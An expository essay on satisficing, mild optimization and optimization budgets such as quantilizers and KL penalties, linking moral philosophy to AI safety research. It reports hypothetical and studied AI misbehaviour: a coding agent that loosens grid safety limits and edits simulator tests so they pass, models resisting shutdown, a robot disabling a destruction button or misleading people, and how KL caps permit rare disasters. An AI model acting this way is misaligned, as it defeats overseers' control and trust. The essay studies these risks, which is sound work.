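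People also have different reasons for settling for less than the best. Looking for the best option takes time and money, so a donor who stops comparing charities after a day may do more good overall than one who compares them for a year. This is Simon's reason, and a maximizer can accept it, because the donor is only saving effort for better uses. Slote made the more radical claim that an agent may choose the lesser good even when they know about the greater one and it requires no more sacrifice. Philip Pettit, who debated the idea with Slote in 1984, objected that such a person has a reason to pick the better option and none to pick the worse. Jamieson and Elliot raised the same objection. If someone can deliver a benefit of N or of N + 1 with equal sacrifice and certainty, it's hard to see how deliberately delivering N could be right.

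Someone may also satisfice on an indicator because the measure may be wrong. Pettit's objection doesn't apply to this reason, because it assumes that N + 1 really is better than N, whereas a ministry knows only that one policy scores 101 and another 100. In the example of the thousand policies, the better policy has the lower score. The moral case against satisficing is therefore a case against settling for less of the target, and a person could accept it completely while still refusing to pursue the last few points of an indicator.

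### Preventing good for no reason

Suppose vaccinating 80 of a village's 100 children counts as good enough. A clinic is set to vaccinate all 100, but an official cancels 20 of the appointments. Eighty children are still vaccinated, so on the simplest satisficing view the official has done nothing wrong.

Ben Bradley's "Against Satisficing Consequentialism" (2006) is the standard statement of this objection. Bradley formulated many versions of the view and argued that they permit what he called the gratuitous prevention of goodness, in which an agent intervenes to make things worse than they would otherwise have been, as long as they stay good enough. According to Slater's "Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!", one of Bradley's versions escapes the objection by appealing to the agent's own sacrifice, but Bradley rejected it because it permits selfish acts that are plainly wrong.

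The philosopher Tim Mulgan had already given a more violent example. A trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. You can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or you can shoot a bystander called Bob so that his body stops it. Shooting Bob saves ten people but kills one, so it does about 90% as much good as using the sandbag. If 90% is good enough, you may shoot Bob. Maximizing consequentialists have trouble with murder too, but they can at least say that a murder they allow leads to the best outcome, while the satisficer has to defend killing Bob even though the sandbag would have saved everyone.

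Raising the threshold doesn't help much. A threshold high enough to forbid shooting Bob, however many people are on the trolley, would also forbid almost all evenings at the cinema, which satisficing was meant to allow.

### Limiting effort instead of results

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, tried to defend satisficing by applying the threshold to the agent's effort instead of the outcome. On this view, morality can demand willpower only up to some limit, X. An act is permissible if no alternative would do more good without taking more willpower than X or than the act itself takes, whichever is greater. The official who cancels vaccinations therefore acts wrongly, since leaving the appointments alone would take no willpower and do more good.

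Chappell measures the burden by willpower because willpower seems to explain better than money or wellbeing why we feel that too much is being asked of us. Someone who has never thought of giving away a large part of their savings faces a much harder demand than someone who accidentally arranged the same donation while sleepwalking and need only refrain from cancelling it, even though both would lose the same amount. Similarly, exercise can be good for a lazy person on balance and still be hard to start. Chappell uses a theory of blame to set X, the ceiling on effort, at roughly as much effort as a person with adequate moral concern would make. Finding kindness difficult doesn't lower the ceiling for vicious people. Chappell still thinks maximizing gives the right account of what there is most reason to do, and uses the ceiling only to settle what a person may do without deserving blame.

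Slater objected with a variation on a case by Joe Horton. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, lose both arms to save one child, or lose both arms to save both children. Most people would say that you may do nothing, but that if you are going to lose your arms anyway, you must save both. Chappell's rule gives the same result, because saving the second child takes no extra willpower. Now suppose the second child has a cold that you would catch, which makes saving both very slightly harder. Saving one child is then the best you can do without the extra effort, so the rule permits it. Slater constructs such cases by making it permissible to do nothing, then offering a small good for five units of effort and an enormous good for slightly more, and the small good could even be brought about by a murder.

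Chappell anticipated part of this and said that the ceiling, X, should vary, so that nobody is permitted to do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a great deal. But if X rises enough to require rescuing both children, everyone must sacrifice their arms, which is the kind of demand the ceiling was meant to prevent.

The rule might compare only acts that take roughly equal effort. Slater considered a donor for whom giving any amount from £50 to £99 feels like about the same effort, while giving £100 feels like more. Fifty pounds saves one child and a hundred saves two. If the donor compares similar levels of effort only once, giving £50 is wrong and giving £99 is fine, even though the extra £49 just buys toys for the rescued child and one more pound would have saved another child. If the donor must keep comparing, each small step leads to the next, and the rule becomes as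 demanding as the one satisficing was supposed to moderate.

A more promising repair forbids an act when some alternative would do much more good per unit of extra effort. Slater's counterexample is a person who hates Bob so much that going for the sandbag instead of the gun would take immense willpower. Measuring effort by what a typical person would need handles this case too, but it ignores how hard the act is for the person who has to do it. That drawback seems minor because, as Slater says, we rarely excuse people from blame because they find it unusually hard to behave decently.

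### Leaving the world better

Jamieson and Elliot thought the deeper fault of satisficing was that any threshold looks arbitrary. If 20% of the best possible result is good enough, they asked, why not 19.9%? Under their alternative, progressive consequentialism, a right act is one that improves the world. Improvement, like maximization, is a natural standard that doesn't require anyone to pick a point on a scale. It also suits a view of morality as a continuing effort, and they quote John Stuart Mill's remark that in an improving society the domain of duty keeps widening as uncommon virtues become common.

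To deal with the choice between N and N + 1, they added an efficiency requirement. People may decide how much effort to make, but they must do as much good as they can with it.

The harder problem is to say what counts as the starting point. Let the world's value today be 100. If a boom is about to raise it to 150 whatever one person does, that person could destroy 49 units of value and still leave the world better than it is today. If a drought is about to lower it to 60, and the most anyone could do is bring it up to 65, nothing they do counts as an improvement. Jamieson and Elliot therefore rejected today's world as the baseline and looked at several others:

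- The world as it would be if the agent did nothing. This handles the boom and the drought, but it puts weight on the line between acting and not acting, which consequentialists distrust. It also goes wrong when every possible act would make things worse, because it then tells the agent to choose the least bad act when they should leave things alone.
- The world as it would be if the agent followed their own inclinations. Gandhi would have to do something extraordinary to improve on that, while a fraudster like Bernard Madoff would need only a little common decency.
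- The world as it would be if a typical person were in the agent's place. Somebody then has to decide what is typical, and the arbitrariness returns.

Jamieson and Elliot settled on the world as it would be without the agent as their baseline. This baseline still allows a naturally kind person, who would have added two units of value without thinking about it, to hold back and add only one. They replied that holding back would take effort, so the efficiency requirement usually forbids it, and that they could accept the result in any remaining cases.

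Evaluators of social programmes already do something similar when they compare results with an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. But the efficiency requirement and Chappell's rule are both dangerous when the measure is flawed. They avoid waste by requiring people to maximize within a limit on effort, which makes sense for people who know what is good. A ministry that applied either rule to recorded abuse would have to adopt whichever policy scored highest for the effort it was making, and that could be suppressing reports, which takes very little effort.

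### Why a modest goal doesn't make a modest agent

In AI, the most natural way to build a satisficer is to give it a goal it can finish. *Mild optimization*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, uses an example from Arbital in which someone asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. The AI's score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to the score, but the AI might still not stop after painting one.

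An agent whose goal is to have at least one pink car wouldn't stop after painting one if it maximizes its expected score, because it can never be completely sure that the car is pink. The paint may not have stuck, or a camera may be faulty. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has a higher expected score than one with a 0.999 chance, and painting a few more cars or guarding the first one raises the chance a little further. As long as using more energy raises the probability at all, the best plan uses all the available energy.

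Governments often set goals of this form. Suppose a ministry passes its review if recorded abuse falls below 500 cases next year. Hiring more inspectors would give it a 95% chance of passing. Closing its abuse hotline as well would raise that to 99%, and also forbidding doctors to file reports would raise it to 99.9%. The ministry gains nothing from bringing the figure down to 300, but the threshold doesn't limit what it will do to make sure of passing. If it wants to be as sure as possible, it will take all three measures.

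A better rule puts the threshold on the expected score and accepts any plan with, say, at least a 0.95 chance of success. The AI may now paint one car and stop. But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also passes, so the rule permits extreme plans as readily as modest ones. Which one the AI picks depends on how it searches. A person would probably think of buying a tin of paint first, but we can't count on an AI to consider plans in the same order.

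The LessWrong entry recommends combining mildness with a small goal and a limit on side effects, since none of them is sufficient alone. An AI that tries hard to minimize its side effects will reduce them towards zero as relentlessly as it would otherwise pursue pink cars, and a small flaw in how it measures side effects could then be disastrous.

### Handing the work to a maximizer

"Satisficers want to become maximisers", a 2011 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, considers an agent that accepts any plan that reaches its threshold. Suppose the agent can turn itself into a maximizer of the same score, or build one. If any plan reaches the threshold, a competent maximizer will find one at least as good, so creating the maximizer is an acceptable plan. It may also be an easy plan to find, because the agent doesn't have to work out how the maximizer would do the job.

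A satisficer has no preference among plans that pass, so it is too strong to say that it "wants" to build a maximizer. According to the LessWrong entry, it is content to build another satisficer and may be equally content to build a maximizer. That is still a problem, because a satisficer that makes many decisions, and doesn't care which acceptable plan it follows, has many chances to create a maximizer and may need only one.

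The change can be small. At many points in a program, an instruction to take the highest-ranked result is as easy to write as one to take a random good result. A threshold alone provides none of the protection against such a change that Taylor's bound gives a quantilizer.

### Aiming for a range

One response is to set an upper limit as well as a lower one. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) designed agents that try to keep their expected results within a given range, called the aspiration set. The range can cover several measures at once. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each sets a joint range for apples, oranges and cost without specifying how many apples an orange is worth. A ministry could similarly ask for recorded distress within one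 range and hours of conversation with residents within another.

Before it acts, the agent works out its feasibility set, which contains every expected result it could bring about. It starts from the last decision and works back to the first. If the feasibility set overlaps with the aspiration set, the agent can do what it was told.

Suppose that only one measure matters and only one decision remains. One action is worth 40, another is worth 100, and the aspiration is 60. Neither action gives 60, so the agent chooses at random. If p is the probability of the second action, it needs

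100p + 40(1 − p) = 60,

which gives p = 1/3.

When a plan has more than one step, the agent passes its aspiration on from each step to the next. Suppose the ministry's budget next year is equally likely to be good or bad. Its two options will be worth 40 and 100 with a good budget, and 0 and 60 with a bad one. The lowest expected result it can achieve is 20, the average of 40 and 0, and the highest is 80, the average of 100 and 60. Its aspiration for the whole plan is 40, a third of the way up that range. Once it learns its budget, it aims a third of the way up the new range, which is 60 if the budget is good and 20 if it is bad. These average 40, which matches its aspiration for the whole plan. Either way, it picks the higher-scoring option with probability 1/3.

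Dima and colleagues proved that their procedure always meets a feasible aspiration, however many measures there are. With several measures the feasibility set has a complicated shape, so the agent approximates it with a simpler one, such as a triangle for two measures. It then shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what is possible after each step. Once the agent has found its reference plans, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of ways an action can lead from one state to another. The proof assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of all outcomes and never returns to an earlier state, but neither assumption holds for a care-home ministry.

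An agent that doesn't need the highest score usually has many ways to succeed, and it can use that freedom to be careful. If the first example had two more actions, worth 55 and 65, the agent could average 60 in several ways.

| Actions mixed | Chance of taking the action worth 100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 100 | 33% | 28 |
| 55 and 100 | 11% | 14 |
| 55 and 65 | 0% | 5 |

An agent that prefers steady results will choose the last mixture over the extreme action. Dima and colleagues also suggested other criteria. One is to avoid situations from which the agent could, through a fault or on purpose, make the future very unpredictable. Another is to stay close to a default, such as what people do in similar tasks, measured by KL divergence. They advised against pushing any of these criteria to the limit and proposed choosing actions at random, with a bias towards safer ones.

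The aspiration applies only to an average, which is its weak point. When 40 and 100 are the only choices, the agent takes the extreme action one time in three, even if that action is building a maximizer. If the action is suppressing reports, the ministry's risk is far higher than the 1% it would face by drawing from the top tenth of its thousand policies. An upper limit doesn't fully solve the pink car problem either. An AI told to succeed with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99 could follow an absurdly thorough plan 97% of the time and do nothing otherwise. Only the safety criteria discourage this, and one of the more useful criteria, closeness to a default, again requires somebody to know what ordinary safe conduct is.

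Aspiration-based agents also deliberately do what Bradley objected to. An agent with an aspiration of 60 takes the action worth 40 two times in three, even though the one worth 100 is available and may take no more effort. If the score is accurate, this simply wastes value, so it makes sense only to the extent that high scores are suspect.

### Language models and thresholds

People who use AI today rarely give it an aspiration set, and instead tell a language model in words what level to aim for. In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues posted BioBlue on LessWrong, a set of tests of how language models handle goals of this kind, modelled on biology and economics. They reported systematic failures resembling those of a runaway optimizer, in which models kept maximizing a quantity after being told to hold it at a level. Telling a model what level is enough evidently does not reliably keep it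 from maximizing.

In December 2025 Pihlakas followed this with a research agenda for training AI on concave utility functions, in which each further unit of something is worth less than the one before. Simon had used the same idea to defend the house seller, since the difference between two satisfactory prices may hardly matter to him. Diminishing returns should make a model less likely to sacrifice everything else for a little more of one thing. But they don't make it mild by themselves, because an agent can still maximize a concave function single-mindedly. The AI with the pink car, for example, had a score that stopped rising after one car.

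Chehade and colleagues (2025) applied thresholds at inference time, while the trained model is writing its answer, so it needs no retraining. Their method maximizes one main objective, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a set level. This is closer to Simon's satisficing than to mild optimization. The thresholds protect the listed qualities, but the method still pushes the main objective as far as they allow, even when that harms qualities nobody listed.

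## Optimization budgets: limiting how hard an indicator is pushed

An optimization budget limits the means an agent can use to find the best result, whereas a threshold limits the result it aims for. A ministry that distrusts its own records of abuse could tell its staff to compare only ten proposals, to stop work after a month, or to stay close to what ministries ordinarily do. AI developers use versions of all three limits.

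### Searching, training and distance

The simplest budget limits the number of options considered. In what AI researchers call best-of-n sampling, the agent draws n options from a base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. This limits optimization pressure only if the options come from the ordinary range. Choosing among ten proposals from consultants whose pay depends on recorded abuse may push the indicator harder than choosing among a thousand from ordinary civil servants, because the consultants have already searched for proposals that score well.

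Developers can also stop training early, since a system that learns from rewards usually scores higher the longer it trains. But one training step can change a system's behaviour a great deal or hardly at all, so a cap on steps doesn't set a fixed limit on how much the behaviour changes. Developers have to work out from experience, or from special stopping rules, how many steps are safe.

The third budget limits how far the agent's behaviour may move from the base distribution, which in this field often goes by the name "base policy". The usual measure of distance is KL divergence. If D(a) is the base probability of an option a, and P(a) is the probability that the agent picks it, then

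KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/D(a)).

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is 0 if the agent behaves exactly like the base distribution, and infinite if the agent ever does something that has a base probability of 0. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain it in terms of evidence. If you watch the agent without knowing whether it is the agent or the base policy, the KL divergence is how much evidence you should expect to see that it is the agent.

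A search budget also limits KL divergence. For the best of n draws,

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.40 nats for ten draws and 3.62 for a hundred. Researchers long treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit, though a close one when the same option is unlikely to come up twice among the draws. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. However many draws the agent makes, the most it can do is pick the better outcome every time, which costs ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula meanwhile grows without end.

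### Paying for distance

Developers often charge the agent for KL divergence instead of capping it. The agent then maximizes

(expected score) − β × KL(P‖D),

where β is the price of a nat. Many developers train language models this way, with the model as it was before any training on rewards as the base policy. If s(a) is the score of an option, the solution is

P(a) = D(a) exp(s(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each option keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Marklund and colleagues prove this by rearranging the objective into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between P and this solution. A KL divergence is never negative, so the agent does best when the two are identical.

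With a very high β the agent copies the base distribution, and as β falls towards 0 it approaches a maximizer. A designer who wants a firm cap on divergence can adjust β until the divergence matches the cap. Keeping β fixed is riskier because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. If a ministry switches from counting abuse per hundred residents to per thousand, every score becomes ten times larger, and the same β permits ten times the pressure.

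The ministry with 1,000 policies, one of which suppresses reports, can try each kind of budget.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of suppression | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | at most 1.4 | 1.0% | 85 |
| Best of 100 | at most 3.6 | 9.5% | 42 |
| Penalty, β = 10 | 1.3 | 1.1% | 84 |
| Penalty, β = 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.4% | 76 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 3.8 | 21% | −24 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.0% | 89 |

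Every method has a turning point, and a moderate budget of any kind does far better than picking at random, which has a value of 49. But although the quantilizer and the penalty with β = 3.7 both use 2.3 nats, the penalty is more than three times as likely to lead to suppression.

The gap would widen if suppression scored 200 instead of 101. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so its risk would stay at 1%, but the agent with β = 10 would choose suppression more than 99% of the time.

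### What a KL cap allows

A cap on KL divergence restricts the average shift in probability, so it can permit an enormous shift in something rare. Suppose a disaster has a base probability of one in a million. An agent causes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the base policy. The disaster is now 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence is only

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

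Most of the time an observer would see nothing unusual, so the expected evidence is small. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 produces nearly thirty times as much, ln 10 or about 2.3 nats. But it can't make any outcome more than ten times as likely, so it raises the probability of the disaster from one in a million to at most one in 100,000. An agent limited only to 2.3 nats of expected evidence could cause the disaster one time in five.

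A capped agent has no reason to use its budget to cause a disaster that the indicator scores badly. The danger comes from disasters that score very well, and it grows if the score's errors can be extremely large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) points out that a capped agent can then gain by exploiting huge errors on rare occasions.

Best-of-n sampling shares the quantilizer's stronger protection. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds its distance from the base policy using the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to the largest shifts. For the best of ten draws, the bound on KL divergence, one member of the family, is 1.4 nats. As the weight on large shifts grows, the bound rises towards ln 10, the same figure as for the quantilizer. A designer who fears rare disasters should cap the limiting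 measure, which depends only on the largest shift, even though reaching the same score then takes more nats.

KL divergence is still better than some alternatives. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give the same event. An agent that behaves normally 99% of the time and pursues its score without restraint the other 1% is at most 0.01 away from normal on this measure, even if it does things no person would do. A KL cap rules out anything with a base probability of 0.

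That guarantee weakens when the base policy is a learned imitation of the people its designers trust. Suppose officials never forge records, but a model trained on their files gives forgery a probability of one in 1,000. The model is an excellent imitation, but an agent that copies it has a KL divergence of 0 from the model and an infinite divergence from the officials. Cohen and colleagues proved a more worrying result about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to simpler ones. In an unprecedented situation, its data don't determine what people would do, so it gives some probability to any behaviour with a short description, such as "maximize the score from now on". An agent can therefore wait for a simple, unprecedented event and then pursue its score almost fully while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator modest, however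 cautious the people were.

Training the imitator on more data raises the safe cap extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral with rewards, and the resulting agent did exploit the fact that the base model rarely rules out simple behaviour. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

### How much a safe goal would have to specify

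Designers wouldn't need optimization budgets if they could write down a goal that was safe to maximize. Marklund and colleagues tried to calculate how much information such a goal would need. In their model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes, regardless of how they come about, and gives the agent a proxy for those preferences, fixed in advance. The agent knows exactly how the world works and does whatever maximizes the proxy.

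They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. In the first, an agent knows nothing about the world or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world as it was. The best expected result for such an agent is the "contemporary value". In the second, an agent knows the world perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to what people want, such as making its camera images match a random pattern. A superintelligent robot with that goal could rearrange the world beyond recognition. The best expected result for this kind of agent is the "primordial value".

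Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where the primordial value is near zero and the present world's value is well above it, because almost all possible arrangements of the world are worthless and the present one is a rare exception. They set a safety threshold between the two, at least half a standard deviation above the primordial value, and call any performance below the threshold catastrophic. A competent agent with a wrong goal is enough to cause such a catastrophe, though an agent that hated what people value could do worse and push the result below zero.

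One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to prevent damage when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which risks a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it can't list every such trick in advance.

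Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the designer's preferences:

information ≥ (1/A) × d.

The factor A is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried. The other factor, d, is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. In typical cases, d grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome.

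The factor 1/A arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to list a safe first choice, a second in case the first is out of reach, then a third, and so on. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the agent will go through about a million entries before it finds one it can bring about.

How demanding this is depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5 and a second coin that lands heads one time in 1,000, d is about 4 bits. If A is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues use a different estimate and get an impossible figure. For the coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and test logs. They think specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the plan would need millions or billions of them.

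The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about any other. This assumption conflicts most with ordinary morality. Someone who learns that it is wrong to sedate one resident for the staff's convenience also learns something about how residents should be treated in every care home. A second version of the theorem allows some dependence by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, the values of different groups are independent, and A becomes the probability of reaching a given group.

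Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. This is plausible for a group of nearly identical outcomes, but much less so for a group as broad as "worlds in which nobody sedates residents for convenience", because a capable agent could nearly always bring about some version of it. If a few broad principles settled most of what matters, 1/A would shrink to about 1 and the theorem would require very little. Its force therefore depends on how far moral value follows general rules, an old dispute in ethics that the theorem does not resolve.

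### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues' other main result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent penalized for KL divergence from a default, an even mixture of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing. The optimization pressure, λ, is 1/β in the formula above. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better on average than the default at some pressure above zero. The only other condition is that the policies in the default mixture sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by preferring some to others.

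In the proof, the proxy is the true value multiplied by a small fraction η, plus independent random noise. The smaller η is, the less informative the proxy is about the true value. At zero pressure, the agent copies the default. As pressure starts to rise, expected true value increases at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the default policies. Because η and this variance are both positive, slight pressure must increase expected true value.

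Optimization pressure may not help much. If two equally likely default policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01. If η is also 0.01, expected value initially rises by only 0.0001 per unit of pressure.

More seriously, the law shows only that a suitable proxy and a suitable pressure exist. The proof assumes noise that is as likely to favour a good policy as a bad one, whereas the errors in records of abuse are largest for the policies that hide abuse. A ministry therefore can't infer from the law that light pressure on its own indicator will do any good. In the toy system with five outputs described earlier, one proxy did harm from the first step.

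### Stopping when things get worse

If a budget is fixed in advance, somebody has to choose its size. Neth's "chill optimization" instead uses experience to decide when to stop. The planner builds the best proxy available and starts optimizing for it. If things get worse overall, the planner stops, tries to build a better proxy, and starts again. The planner only has to tell whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it.

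Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy, where people often sense that a reform has gone wrong before they can say by how much. It doesn't guarantee an improvement, since things may get worse as soon as the planner starts, but it prevents the planner from continuing all the way to the worst result.

Stopping when results get worse can fail if the results are delayed. The planner who pursued happiness at the expense of beauty moved through worlds worth 6.00, 6.58, 6.00, 5.17 and 4.25. A planner who sees each result immediately stops at the third world, no worse off than at the start. If results take one step to show, the planner learns about the drop to 6.00 only after moving to the world worth 5.17. In care homes the lag could be years, because residents' children may notice neglect first and inspectors last.

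The planner also has to know why things are changing. Life in care homes may get worse during an epidemic even though a new policy is helping, and a planner who stops at that point abandons a good policy. A growing economy may also improve residents' lives enough to hide the harm a policy is slowly doing, so the planner sees no reason to stop. Neth's model leaves out such outside causes, and Neth acknowledges that they are hard to tell apart from the effects of optimization.

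The method also works only if harm arrives gradually. The policy of suppressing reports does all its damage at once and makes that damage harder for the planner to see. A ministry needs a source of information that the policy can't affect, such as visits by relatives or an independent inspectorate.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the optimization. Governments may have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a target after it has begun to do harm, and an AI system may resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of such resistance in language models, though it is unclear how much of it is role-play. Neth still argues that getting a system to accept shutdown is probably easier than finding a perfect proxy for every situation.

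### A measure of human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) combined a moral indicator, human power, with a limit on how hard a robot may push it. By power they mean the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The robot needs only a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had a given goal, and it doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. They revised the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's view that welfare consists largely in what people are able to do and be.

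The calculation has five steps.

1. For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates the probability that the person will attain it, and counts distant success for less. The estimate allows for mistakes, habits and what other people are likely to do.
2. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. The result is the person's power in bits. Someone who can be sure of attaining either of two goals has 1 bit. Someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has 0 bits, because squaring favours reliable options.
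3. It combines everyone's power into one figure in a way that gives most weight to those with least. For each person it takes 2 to the power of −ξ times their bits, where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. It adds these amounts up, and the smaller the total, the better.
4. It combines the figures for present and future, again with extra weight on the worst periods, and marks down uncertain futures.
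5. It chooses an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions that lead to more long-term power.

The 2025 paper uses ξ = 1, which makes two people with 2 bits each better off by this measure than two people with 1 and 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham wanted to protect a person's last choice between two options, and proved that no gain to one other person who already has such a choice can make up for taking it away.

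This protection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose three people each have two options, so their total in step 3 is ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5. If one person loses their only choice and is left with one option, while the other two get five options each, the total falls to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. In general, according to the 2026 paper, a person's last choice is safe from any gains to k other people, each with 1 bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against a thousand others therefore takes a ξ of about 10, and against eight billion, about 33.

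### How soft is soft enough?

The parameter β_r controls the last step. At 0 the robot acts at random, and at infinity it always takes the action with the highest score. In between, each extra bit of long-term power makes an action 2^β_r times as likely, which is 32 times at β_r = 5. This is the exponential solution from before, with a base distribution in which every available action is equally likely. (Confusingly, a high β_r means more pressure, while a high β in the KL penalty means less.)

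Heitzig and Potham keep β_r finite because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power and the robot's model of the world will contain errors. How much this helps depends on how common the errors are. Suppose 99 actions are equally good, and one harmful action looks 1 bit better than each of them. The robot picks the harmful one 2% of the time at β_r = 1, 24% at β_r = 5 and 91% at β_r = 10.

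Softness also makes good behaviour less reliable. If leaving a pause button working is a tenth of a bit better than disabling it, a robot with β_r = 5 will still disable it about 41% of the time.

The 2025 paper tested the idea in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a person and a goal. The robot wasn't told the goal and was only trying to increase the person's options. With β_r = 5, it still learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test included only one person, so it couldn't show how the robot would settle conflicts between people.

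Heitzig and Potham worked out analytically what the robot would do in other simple situations. It would ask for confirmation before obeying an order, in case the person had made a mistake. If the person errs 10% of the time and is very patient, the robot in the 2026 paper asks once and then obeys, whereas in the 2025 version it asked twice. It would make binding promises about its future behaviour so that people could plan around it. It would usually divide money equally and follow social norms that help people coordinate.

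Other predictions are less reassuring. The robot would tend to keep a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. In one example, where the robot's help is worth 10 bits, it leaves the pause button working only if it expects people to press the button less than about one time in eleven. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them less able to reach their goals. And it might gain more power than it gives people, for instance by doing research that only it can understand.

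### Maximizing power outright

A robot that maximized this measure would pursue these tendencies wherever they raised the score even slightly. Heitzig and Potham's results on promises and buttons assume a full maximizer, with β_r infinite. Such a robot disables its off switch whenever its model predicts that people will have more power without one, and that prediction could be wrong.

The measure can go wrong even when the robot's model is right. The robot offers a person a menu in which each option leads to a different goal, and longer menus make mistakes more likely. For a person of a certain accuracy, the highest-scoring menu has 19 options and gives 2.4 bits of power, but the person gets what they wanted only 53% of the time. With five options, they would succeed 83% of the time, but the score falls to 1.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham present the limit on menu size as an advantage, since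 older measures of empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Still, most people choosing a doctor or a care home would surely prefer the shorter menu.

The score also omits some things people value besides being able to get what they want, such as honesty, or company that nobody had to arrange. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a maximizer would give these up wherever doing so freed resources for more power. A finite β_r slows this down, but the robot still favours the same actions. If lying to people really raises their measured power by several bits, a soft maximizer will usually lie too.

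Heitzig and Potham mention a more modest use for the measure. A robot could help its user with an ordinary task and treat human power as a constraint, ruling out actions that would leave people with less power in the long run than they have now.

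## The case for maximizing, and the value given up by stopping short

Random draws, thresholds and budgets limit how hard anyone may optimize a bad indicator, but they don't fix it. A maximizer can answer that people should fix the indicator instead. If a ministry judges policies by recorded abuse, policies that stop people reporting abuse will look better than they are. The ministry should send in independent inspectors, count the abuse they find, and then choose the best policy. If it instead draws at random from the top tenth of policies, it will nearly always get something worse than the best, because of a fault that somebody could have repaired.

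No repair will be complete, so the maximizer's proposal has a second part. The agent should treat the indicator as evidence about the target, track how reliable that evidence is, and keep learning about the target as it acts. It still picks the option with the highest expected value, but that value is now its best estimate of how well the option serves the target, which may be well below the indicator's score. The agent therefore discounts suspiciously high scores without being told to hold back.

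### Correcting for the optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why we should be suspicious of high scores even when nobody has manipulated them, an effect also known as regressional Goodhart. Suppose three options each have a true value of 0, and our estimates of them are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will still average about 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

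The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. With three options spaced one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three units, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported.

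Their remedy is to combine each score with what the chooser already knew about options of that kind, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the result is

expected true value = m + S/(S + N) × (score − m),

where m is the average true value of such options, S is the variance of their true values and N is the variance of the errors. When S and N are equal, the estimate keeps half of the score's excess over the average. If charities of some type save 10 lives on average for a given sum, and one scores 30, a donor should expect it to save 20. If N is three times S, the estimate keeps only a quarter of the excess, and the donor should expect 15.

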